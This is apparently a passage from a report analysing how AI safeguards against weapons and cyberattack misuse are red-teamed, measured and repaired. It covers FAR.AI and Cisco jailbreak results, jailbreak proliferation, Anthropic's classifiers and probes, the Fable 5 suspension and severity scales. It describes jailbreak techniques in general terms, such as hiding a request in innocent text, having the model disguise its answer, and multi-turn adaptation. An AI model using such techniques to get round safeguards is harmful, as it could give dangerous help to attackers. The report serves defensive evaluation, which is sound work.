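Anthropic's bounties use the same three-quarters threshold, since a high-risk vulnerability must get answers to at least six of eight questions. But an attack is much less likely to pass by luck on FAR.AI's larger set. If an attack worked on each question half the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on at least six of eight about 14% of the time, but almost never on at least 54 of 72.

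Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least four were tried on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were run on the full set. The first screen rejects few good attacks, since one that works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing it.

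| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The averages are what FAR.AI spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok (63 × $58) and $5,000 for Gemini (18 × $278). Timm and colleagues also estimated more realistically what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend. They assumed that the attacker tries the combinations one at a time and confirms each promising one on about 100 requests, and they allowed for many successful attacks being near-copies of each other. They estimated that a jailbreak in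 any domain except biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. In biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for either model, the estimate is more than $14,000 for both.

So the claim that Gemini broke for under $300 holds only for the simpler average. The difference hardly matters to a determined attacker, who could afford either amount. More importantly, both prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues say that for someone who would have to build it from nothing, the figures are useful only for comparing models.

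### The experienced red-teamer and the random search

FAR.AI's results also show how much one person's judgment can add. The random search and the red-teamer used the same building blocks, but 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal against Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer's skill was mostly in knowing which building blocks to leave out, because many did nothing or made an attack worse.

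This skill made no difference against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it didn't uncover new kinds of weakness in the other two models. Random attacks and the red-teamer's attacks nearly always did best in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. An inexpensive random search can therefore identify a weak safeguard fairly well, although it greatly underestimates the number of ways to break it.

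Breaking the strongest systems probably takes different methods rather than better combinations of familiar ones. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they cost much more to run, but acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share of universal attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, since a share of that size would produce no successes about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). FAR.AI converts this kind of limit into a minimum cost. The minimum is the same for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found no universal attack, so the $14,000 figure can't show whether Claude or GPT is stronger. The figure also applies only to an attacker who searches the same collection of attacks in the same way. AISI's experts, for example, might spend more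 or less.

### Biology as the exception

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that produced harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, that $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one of the five domains. In biology, none of the attacks behind the cost estimates was universal against any of the four models.

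This exception matters because biological weapons are among the dangers developers have worked hardest to guard against. FAR.AI did not find that Grok and Gemini offer cheap, reliable help with a biological weapon, although a reader who saw only the overall ranking would conclude that they do. Ten of the red-teamer's biology attacks had worked on an earlier version, Grok 4.3, so xAI appears to have fixed that weakness while leaving the other domains about as exposed as before.

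However, errors by the automated graders may explain part of the result. FAR.AI's own red-teamers read 600 answers and compared their judgments with the graders'. The graders rarely marked a harmless answer as harmful, but in biology they missed 20 of the 60 genuine jailbreaks. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67%, below the 75% needed.

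The errors can't be spread that evenly. If they were, scores in explosives would have been capped at 73%, because the graders missed 27% of genuine jailbreaks there, yet the team found universal jailbreaks in that area. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence of a strong safeguard than it looks. The zeros for Claude and GPT are more convincing, because people who checked 200 answers from earlier versions of those models found no genuine jailbreaks, so the graders had none to miss.

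### Why Cisco reached a different conclusion

In the same month, the Wall Street Journal reported on Cisco tests that seemed to contradict FAR.AI. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

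The Next Web reported success rates of 8% to 88% alongside these findings, and its headline could lead readers to think that up to 88% of bioweapon requests succeeded. The range matches the one *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) had reported in May for harmful requests of all kinds, including hate speech, profanity and murder. Most subjects received only about five extended attacks per model, far too few for a reliable rate on any one of them.

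| | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Cisco, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four current flagships | 15 models, none of them among FAR.AI's four |
| Requests | Weapons, explosives and cyberattacks | Harmful requests of all kinds |
| Attacks | Fixed in advance | Adapted during the conversation |
| Counts as a success | One attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests | Any attack that achieves its aim |
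| Best result | No universal jailbreaks | 7.89% of extended attacks succeeded |

Different definitions of success account for much of the disagreement. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% of Cisco's extended attacks succeeded. If an attack succeeded on that share of FAR.AI's requests, it would obtain about eight answers in a domain, but it needs 54 to count as a success. Cisco could therefore report that a model was vulnerable while FAR.AI reported that it had resisted, even if the model behaved the same way in both tests.

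The more useful definition depends on the attacker. FAR.AI measures the reliability that an untrained person would need for a long project, but a poisoner who needs only one answer can keep trying. If each attempt has an 11.16% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 45% of the time (1 − 0.8884^5). Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence helps, as Chang said.

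Chang's conclusion is also very hard to disprove, because a single successful attack is enough to support it. Nobody has built a safeguard that never fails, so testing only whether a model can fail gives the same result for good systems and bad ones. Cisco's percentages are more informative than the headline. Between 11% and 25% of the extended attacks worked against the Claude and GPT models, compared with 73% against Gemini 3 Pro and 88% against one version of Grok. This ranking is broadly the same as FAR.AI's.

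Definitions are only part of the explanation, because Cisco's attackers could also adapt. Their success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 18% with single messages and 73% in extended conversations, which suggests that FAR.AI's fixed attacks may miss a lot. But attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite succeeded about 35 percentage points less often in extended conversations. That is odd, because an attacker who can send several messages can always start with the one that works on its own. The two tests probably used requests of different difficulty, which would affect the comparison for Gemini as well.

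Test results also depend on how the model is set up. When Cisco turned on step-by-step reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of extended attacks fell from 88% to 43%. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, so a customer using a faster, cheaper setting might have a less secure model than the one ranked on the leaderboard. Cisco tested models without the content filters and standing instructions that a finished product may add.

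Cisco sells protection against these attacks, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the findings were meant to inform the company's AI Defense product. The article also quoted the argument that if no model is safe by itself, security has to move outside the model. That is sensible advice, and Anthropic's classifiers follow the same principle, but Cisco also benefits if customers believe it. There is little reason to distrust the numbers, because Conley and Chang published their margins of error and warned that their results don't describe finished products. The commercial interest is more likely to affect which results Cisco emphasizes.

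These disputes are hard to settle without a common test. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

A contractor working for a developer usually has the least independence, because the client pays, decides what to test and can keep the report private. AISI has more, since the British government funds it. But it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for much of its access, and a company that disliked its findings could presumably withdraw. AISI can also tell the public that it broke every system without saying which one took 10 minutes and which took seven hours, so customers can't find out.

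That silence has some benefits. Companies may share more with a team that won't embarrass them, and AISI's aim is to get weaknesses fixed. The arrangement is much less useful to a buyer choosing between two chatbots or a legislator deciding whether one company is neglecting its safeguards.

FAR.AI gave up most of the inside access but was free to name companies. It chose the models, requests and threshold itself. Before publishing, it sent the companies an unredacted version so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. The public version omits operational details, but governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full one. This lets qualified outsiders check the evidence, which the bounties' secrecy rules generally prevent.

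FAR.AI has interests of its own, because it wants governments to use its minimum standard for safeguards when they buy AI systems. It published the standard alongside the leaderboard, which tests models against the attacks in the standard. A company could improve its ranking by training against those particular attacks. FAR.AI says it will update both the standard and the leaderboard as attacks change, which should make this harder.

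Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers working without a company's invitation have no safe and reliable way to tell developers about the jailbreaks they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped to write its leaderboard report, so he is arguing partly on behalf of organizations like his own. But if they are right, developers lose too, because a researcher who fears the consequences of reporting a jailbreak may not report it.

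## How a discovered attack is turned into a stronger safeguard

When someone reports a working jailbreak, the developer can use it to repair the safeguard. The developer reproduces the attack, works out which part of the system failed and generates variants of the attack. It then retrains the classifier on those variants and checks that the new version doesn't block too many harmless requests. Next, it asks people whose attacks were not in the training data to try to jailbreak the new version. If they succeed, the developer repeats the process with the attacks they report.

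### Finding out what failed

A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a jailbreak that worked for its finder may have succeeded by chance. Running it repeatedly before the repair gives the developer the baseline success rate needed to measure how much the repair helped.

The right repair depends on the cause. If the classifier gave a dangerous exchange a low score, it needs better training examples. If the constitution omitted the subject, the developer has to add it first. If the model complied with a request it should have refused, more refusal training may help, but that changes the model for every customer.

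Retraining a classifier doesn't help if it classified the attack correctly but the surrounding software didn't act on its output, as happened in Anthropic's first bounty. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end, because even a perfect classifier is useless if it is misconfigured.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak may learn to recognize little else. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model to generate more attacks from the few a developer has observed, a method called jailbreak proliferation. The model reads one jailbreak, summarizes how it works and writes another in the same style for a different harmful request. Unlike automated red teaming, which looks for new kinds of attack, proliferation deliberately produces variations on one that already works.

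The team tried this on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each protected by Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that screens users' messages. They took one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies, had a model attempt 1,000 variants per strategy, and retrained the classifier on the results. They then tested it on the same strategies applied to new requests, and on altered versions of the strategies that were left out of the retraining. The requests came from a general collection of harmful behaviors rather than a set about weapons.

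The attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on the strategies the classifier had seen and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. The team also had a model write text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. These rules did well on the seen strategies but lost much more of their effect than the classifier did on the unseen ones, presumably because wording is the easiest thing for an attacker to change.

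Most of the benefit depended on the number of variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on many copies of the observed jailbreaks alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered the success rate by about 40%, although the rate did not fall steadily across the models in between.

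Retraining barely increased the number of harmless requests the classifier refused. But the harmless examples in its training data came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that the team also used to count false positives. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned to recognize WildChat conversations. A developer repairing a real product should therefore check false positives on traffic that was not used in the retraining.

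The 15-fold figure also calls for caution, because the researchers chose the unseen variants, which were modifications of six familiar strategies. An attacker who studies the repaired classifier to find what it still misses is harder to stop, and the paper warns that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks around it.

### Whether the repair comes in time

With rapid response, a developer expects some attacks to succeed and tries to limit how long they keep working, which requires noticing them. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slow check could recognize a jailbroken answer after the user had received it, even if no check was fast enough to stop it. Weapons requests are rare, which would make successful attacks harder to notice in a live service. The team suggests bounties as another source of early reports and notes that monitoring works best if most people who discover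 jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

How much the delay matters depends on the attacker. A repair after a few days could interrupt an untrained person's long project before much harm was possible, but a poisoner who needs one answer may have finished before anyone reads the transcript. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction and say rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm. Account bans can help in such cases because they limit how many attempts anyone gets.

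Peng and two of his coauthors, Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez, also co-wrote Anthropic's constitutional classifiers paper, which appeared about two months later. Its training pipeline uses a related technique, rewriting synthetic questions in the style of known jailbreaks. The two methods differ mainly in timing, since the pipeline generates variants of known attacks before release and rapid response does the same for new attacks afterward.

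### When more examples are not enough

Anthropic's 2026 redesign began with attacks found in further testing of the older system, which had separate classifiers for the question and the answer. The attacks exposed two general weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text, so the input classifier did not detect it. Others got Claude to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could have understood it without the question, and the output classifier received only the answer. Retraining alone probably couldn't have stopped these attacks, because extra training examples can't supply information that a classifier never receives.

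These attacks also made Claude less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they applied two of the attacks to the same questions, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The first attack therefore left Claude only slightly better than chance, while the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. The team was more worried by this difference than reassured by the average loss, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

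Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges Claude's answer together with the user's message. It reads the message first, then reads the answer in small batches as it appears. The team built it without a special training method, by taking an input classifier already trained in the usual way on synthetic data and having it continue reading into the answer.

In Anthropic's bounties, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the older pair of classifiers. Seeing the question alongside the answer may not be the only reason, because the new system also checked answers with a more capable model. It used a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Haiku for everything, while the older system used a smaller model for answers. This also made the new system about 50% more expensive to run.

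### Screening cheaply first

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running the main classifier on every exchange wastes most of the money spent on it. Cunningham and colleagues first screened exchanges with a weaker classifier, about a third of the size and cost of the main one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because flagged exchanges go to the main classifier instead of being refused immediately. The team set the weaker classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming, and it flagged about 10% of traffic.

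If the stronger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of this cascade is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The lightweight first stage accounts for about 77% of that total because it runs on everything. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the newer model in the second stage produced a threefold reduction by itself, so the cascade contributed less than the overall reduction suggests.

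To reduce compute further, the team replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which reuses Claude's own computations. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is complicated because each label applies to a whole exchange. An answer that turns harmful halfway through is labeled harmful from the start, while another answer might open with the same words and stay harmless. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing dangerous has appeared yet.

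Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each position in the text its own weight in the loss:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ), summed over all positions s

Here z_t is the probe's score at position t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger an alarm. Higher scores indicate text that looks more harmful. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If an answer has scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three positions, the last one gets about 95% of the weight. In a harmful answer, low scores at the opening therefore add almost nothing to the loss, as long as later scores are high. In a harmless answer, one high score dominates the loss, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to interrupt the user.

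This worked better for probes than the blend of current and highest scores that Anthropic used in 2025. The team trained the probe on about a quarter of its exchange data because more examples did not help. Other researchers have also found that probes stop improving early.

### Combining the two scores

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe watches every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The system then combines their scores:

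z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, and positive values mean harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe estimates a 90% probability of harm and the classifier estimates 30%. Their logits are about 2.20 and −0.85, so the final score is 0.55 × 2.20 − 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 70%. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on its threshold.

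Averaging two detectors' scores helps when they make different mistakes. The scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so each was more likely to correct the other. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, but these false alarms do fairly little harm when it is used as a first stage.

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic in the background, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second look, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

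| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports a fortyfold reduction in computation by comparing the last system with the single exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43). Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. The computation required is now small enough that it is no longer much of a reason to leave a model unguarded.

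The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in Anthropic's 2025 paper, which makes the improvement in false positives look larger, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on only 5,000 conversations. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems in between. These small differences don't mean much, since the systems guarded different models and Anthropic measured them at different times.

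### Testing on unfamiliar attackers

To choose the probe's design, the team compared candidates on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to obtain dangerous CBRN information. The team included only red-teamers whose attacks had never been used to train the classifiers.

A random split between training and test data would have made the test much easier. Someone who finds a promising trick sends it repeatedly with small changes. Suppose 100 people each send 70 exchanges, and a developer sets aside a random tenth for testing. Each test exchange would then have about 63 others by the same person in the training data, many of them nearly identical. A classifier could score well just by memorizing people's habits, much as Fomin's probes could identify which dataset an example came from. Splitting by person keeps these near-copies out of the training data. It also resembles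 the situation after release, when attacks come from people whose work the developer has never seen.

In this test, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, which did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier that costs much more to run. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

The result is probably somewhat optimistic. The team chose the weights for each combination of detectors on the same 7,000 exchanges it used to report the results. That probably did little harm, since equal weights worked almost as well, but the team also used those exchanges to compare loss functions, window sizes and numbers of layers. An attack counted as blocked if the classifier reacted at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. The team limited the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, which leaves out the very long inputs that caused one of Google DeepMind's probes to miss most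 attacks.

Repeated testing makes any benchmark less trustworthy. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 400 attacks. On average, each version will miss 20. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest version will typically miss only about 12, for an apparent miss rate of 3%. The developer keeps that version and reports progress, although its true miss rate is still 5%.

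Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying solely on synthetic benchmarks can lead to this kind of overfitting to a limited set of cases, and say that developers also need periodic human red teaming. Their final system then went through a bounty campaign, which is better evidence than the 7,000 old exchanges because the participants could adapt. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a later paper, published in November 2026, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

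### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a commercial model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a single report of a bypass. The case concerned cybersecurity rather than CBRN weapons, and it began with a demonstration by researchers, not a known attack, but it is still the clearest public example of a safeguard being repaired under pressure.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, with classifiers meant to keep it from helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

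After learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* called this the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

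Anthropic complied but objected that the government was reacting to a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

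If those tests are right, the particular answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. But the tests don't show whether the same technique could have drawn out something that only Fable 5 could do. Researchers often demonstrate a bypass on a mild example, and the risk depends on how much further it extends. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but its account does not reproduce the report, so readers have to rely on the company's description. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who argue that even limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are dangerous, also call this one an "alleged narrow" jailbreak.

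Part of the dispute comes from how Anthropic sets its classifiers. They block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Someone can therefore get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says this is what happened in the Amazon finding. An outsider who sees a model do something its safeguards were supposed to block can't easily tell whether the bypass reached something dangerous or only something in the margin.

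Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behavior and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. *Rapid Response* would class this as a result on a seen attack. Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the technique, and *Rapid Response* found that protection was weaker against altered attacks. The US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

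The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The repair's new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passed those requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that even before the suspension, users had complained that the model was too restrictive.

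A developer can later make a safeguard block fewer harmless requests, when it has more time. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's separate biology safeguards after complaints that they blocked basic questions. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules behind the classifier with expert advice, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful content. In tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to another model after the change, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. This suggests that most of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model, so many professional biologists gained little.

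### A common scale for severity

Anthropic argued that the suspension had exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Developers need one to decide which reports to fix first, and governments need one to decide when to intervene. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools, including weaker models, already offer.
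- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic published an early draft after Fable 5 returned. It adds the four scores into an initial rating, from informational at zero to a critical band called CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would score very low for capability gain and probably for breadth too.

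Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3 and the scores are added. A jailbreak that is broad, easy and widely known but offers nothing beyond existing tools would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. One that gives a major new capability, but only for a narrow task and after skilled work, might score 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. Most people would want the second one fixed first, even though it scores lower. Multiplying capability gain by the other scores would avoid this, since a jailbreak that adds nothing would then score zero. The draft uses the sum only for an initial rating, so there may be room for judgment afterward.

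In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework for grading AI jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the system security researchers use to rate ordinary software flaws. The framework has four scores from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, so the details may change.

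Applying such a scale to biological or chemical weapons would be harder. Anthropic could give the same software to several models and see whether each found the same flaw, but nobody can safely check in the same way whether a weapons answer works. A developer could compare the answer with those of weaker models or with published sources, but specialists would have to judge whether the differences mattered. Breadth and ease of use would be simpler to score, because bounty results already show how many questions an attack answers and how long it took to find.

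## Estimating real risk from staged attacks

A severity scale ranks jailbreaks against each other. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer also has to estimate how often real attackers would succeed and how much harm they would cause. A bounty or red-team campaign provides only counts of people, queries, hours and successes. Turning those counts into an estimate of harm takes several calculations, each adding an assumption the campaign did not test.

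### What zero findings can rule out

In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the estimated 183 active participants found an attack that answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. That doesn't mean their chance of finding one was zero. Suppose each of n participants independently had the same probability p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. A common convention is to treat p as too high to be plausible if everyone would fail less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is where:

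(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 183 participants, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 183, or about 1.6% per person.

A 1.6% chance of success per person adds up across many people. Anthropic's public demonstration attracted 339 participants. If each had a 1.6% chance, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, and one is enough if that person shares the method. The first bounty's result is therefore consistent with the demonstration, where someone found a universal jailbreak. The demonstration's system was also probably easier to break, which would make a success there even more likely.

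The limit also depends on what one counts. Dividing by the 405 people Anthropic invited would lower it to 0.7%, but that count includes people who never seriously tried. Dividing by the estimated 4,720 hours of work gives a limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The hourly limit is more useful for assessing persistent attackers, because the participants averaged only 26 hours each. If every hour were equally productive, someone who worked for 500 hours could have up to a 27% chance of success (1 − e^(−500/1,573)).

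Nor would the count be zero under a looser definition of success, since nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions.

All these limits assume that attackers come from the same population as the people tested and work under the same conditions. This assumption is the most likely to fail. Experts who were not part of Anthropic's later bounty found universal jailbreaks in a system from which no participant had obtained fully detailed answers to every question, so a limit calculated from the participants' results would have been badly wrong for the experts.

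### Comparing one finding with thirteen

Campaigns that find vulnerabilities allow comparisons between safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues reported 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries for Anthropic's older pair of classifiers and one in 198,000 for its final system. The older system's rate is nearly four times as high, but one finding is weak evidence for the final system's rate.

The margins of error in the table come from applying the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, to Anthropic's published counts. Anthropic did not calculate these margins.

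| System | Vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Activation probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals overlap heavily. Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. The final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or about 22%. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final campaign. The probability that at most one did so is:

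0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

Luck alone would therefore produce a gap at least this favorable to the final system about 15% of the time, three times the usual 5% cutoff. These counts alone don't establish whether the final system is more robust. By the same method, its true vulnerability rate could be anywhere from less than 1% of the older system's to 1.8 times as high.

The result also depends heavily on one participant. If the only participant who succeeded had given up, the probability would have been about 0.04 and the improvement would have counted as statistically significant. A longer campaign with roughly the same success rate would have given stronger evidence. With four vulnerabilities in another 695,000 queries, the probability would have been about 0.02.

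Comparing the older system with all three newer ones, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives a probability of about 0.045. This is somewhat better evidence that the redesign helped. But the three newer systems differ from one another, and Anthropic changed the prizes and half the questions partway through. The comparison was also chosen after seeing the results, which makes a borderline figure less convincing.

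Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat queries as independent trials. If someone sends a hopeless idea 200 times with small changes, those queries provide hardly more evidence than the first few. Successes also cluster, since someone who has broken a safeguard once knows where to look for a second weakness.

Suppose the 13 vulnerabilities in the older system came from only seven separate discoveries. Comparing seven discoveries with one raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.44, so the difference would be close to what luck would produce. Developers could make such comparisons much more informative by publishing the number of active participants and distinct attack ideas in each campaign.

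The newer classifiers see the question and answer together, and they did well on attacks from unfamiliar red-teamers. These are better reasons to believe in the improvement than these counts are.

### From single answers to a finished process

A safeguard that sometimes fails may still make a weapons project unlikely to succeed, because the project involves many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker must complete N steps in sequence and failure at any step ends the project.

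The attacker in the model is based on the most successful participant in the first bounty, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. The modeled attacker therefore has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

The chance of completing the process is higher, because a partial answer may be enough. Sharma and colleagues assumed that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time with less. They gave the attacker a partial answer whenever a detailed one was unavailable, so the chance of completing a step is:

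0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

| Steps | Unguarded model | Guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues simulated attackers and reported a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. The average in the table fell less, presumably because a few lucky attackers raise it.

They called the model illustrative and said it probably overstates attackers' abilities, because it uses the best of more than a hundred participants, and the participants had feedback that a real attacker wouldn't get. Six successes out of ten is also a very small sample. The usual 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the chance of completing ten steps anywhere from 0.8% to 33%.

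Retries make a larger difference. The model gives the attacker one chance at each step, but nothing stops a person from rewording a question. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would rise quickly with the number of attempts allowed:

- One attempt per step: 0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%
- Two attempts per step: 0.84^10 ≈ 17%
- Three attempts per step: 0.936^10 ≈ 52%

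Real attackers would gain less than this. A question that the classifier has blocked once is more likely to be blocked again, repeated attempts may lead to a ban, and an untrained person can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Still, the tiny probability of success with a single attempt per step is a poor guide to the chances of someone with time and several accounts.

Independence between the steps matters just as much. Suppose half of all attackers have a method that works 90% of the time and the other half have one that works 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets all ten answers is now:

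0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.3^10 ≈ 17%

Nearly all of that comes from the attackers with the better method. In the extreme case, 60% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have no working method, so 60% get every answer. A universal jailbreak's successes are correlated across steps, so a model in which each step succeeds or fails independently leaves out the attack that developers fear most.

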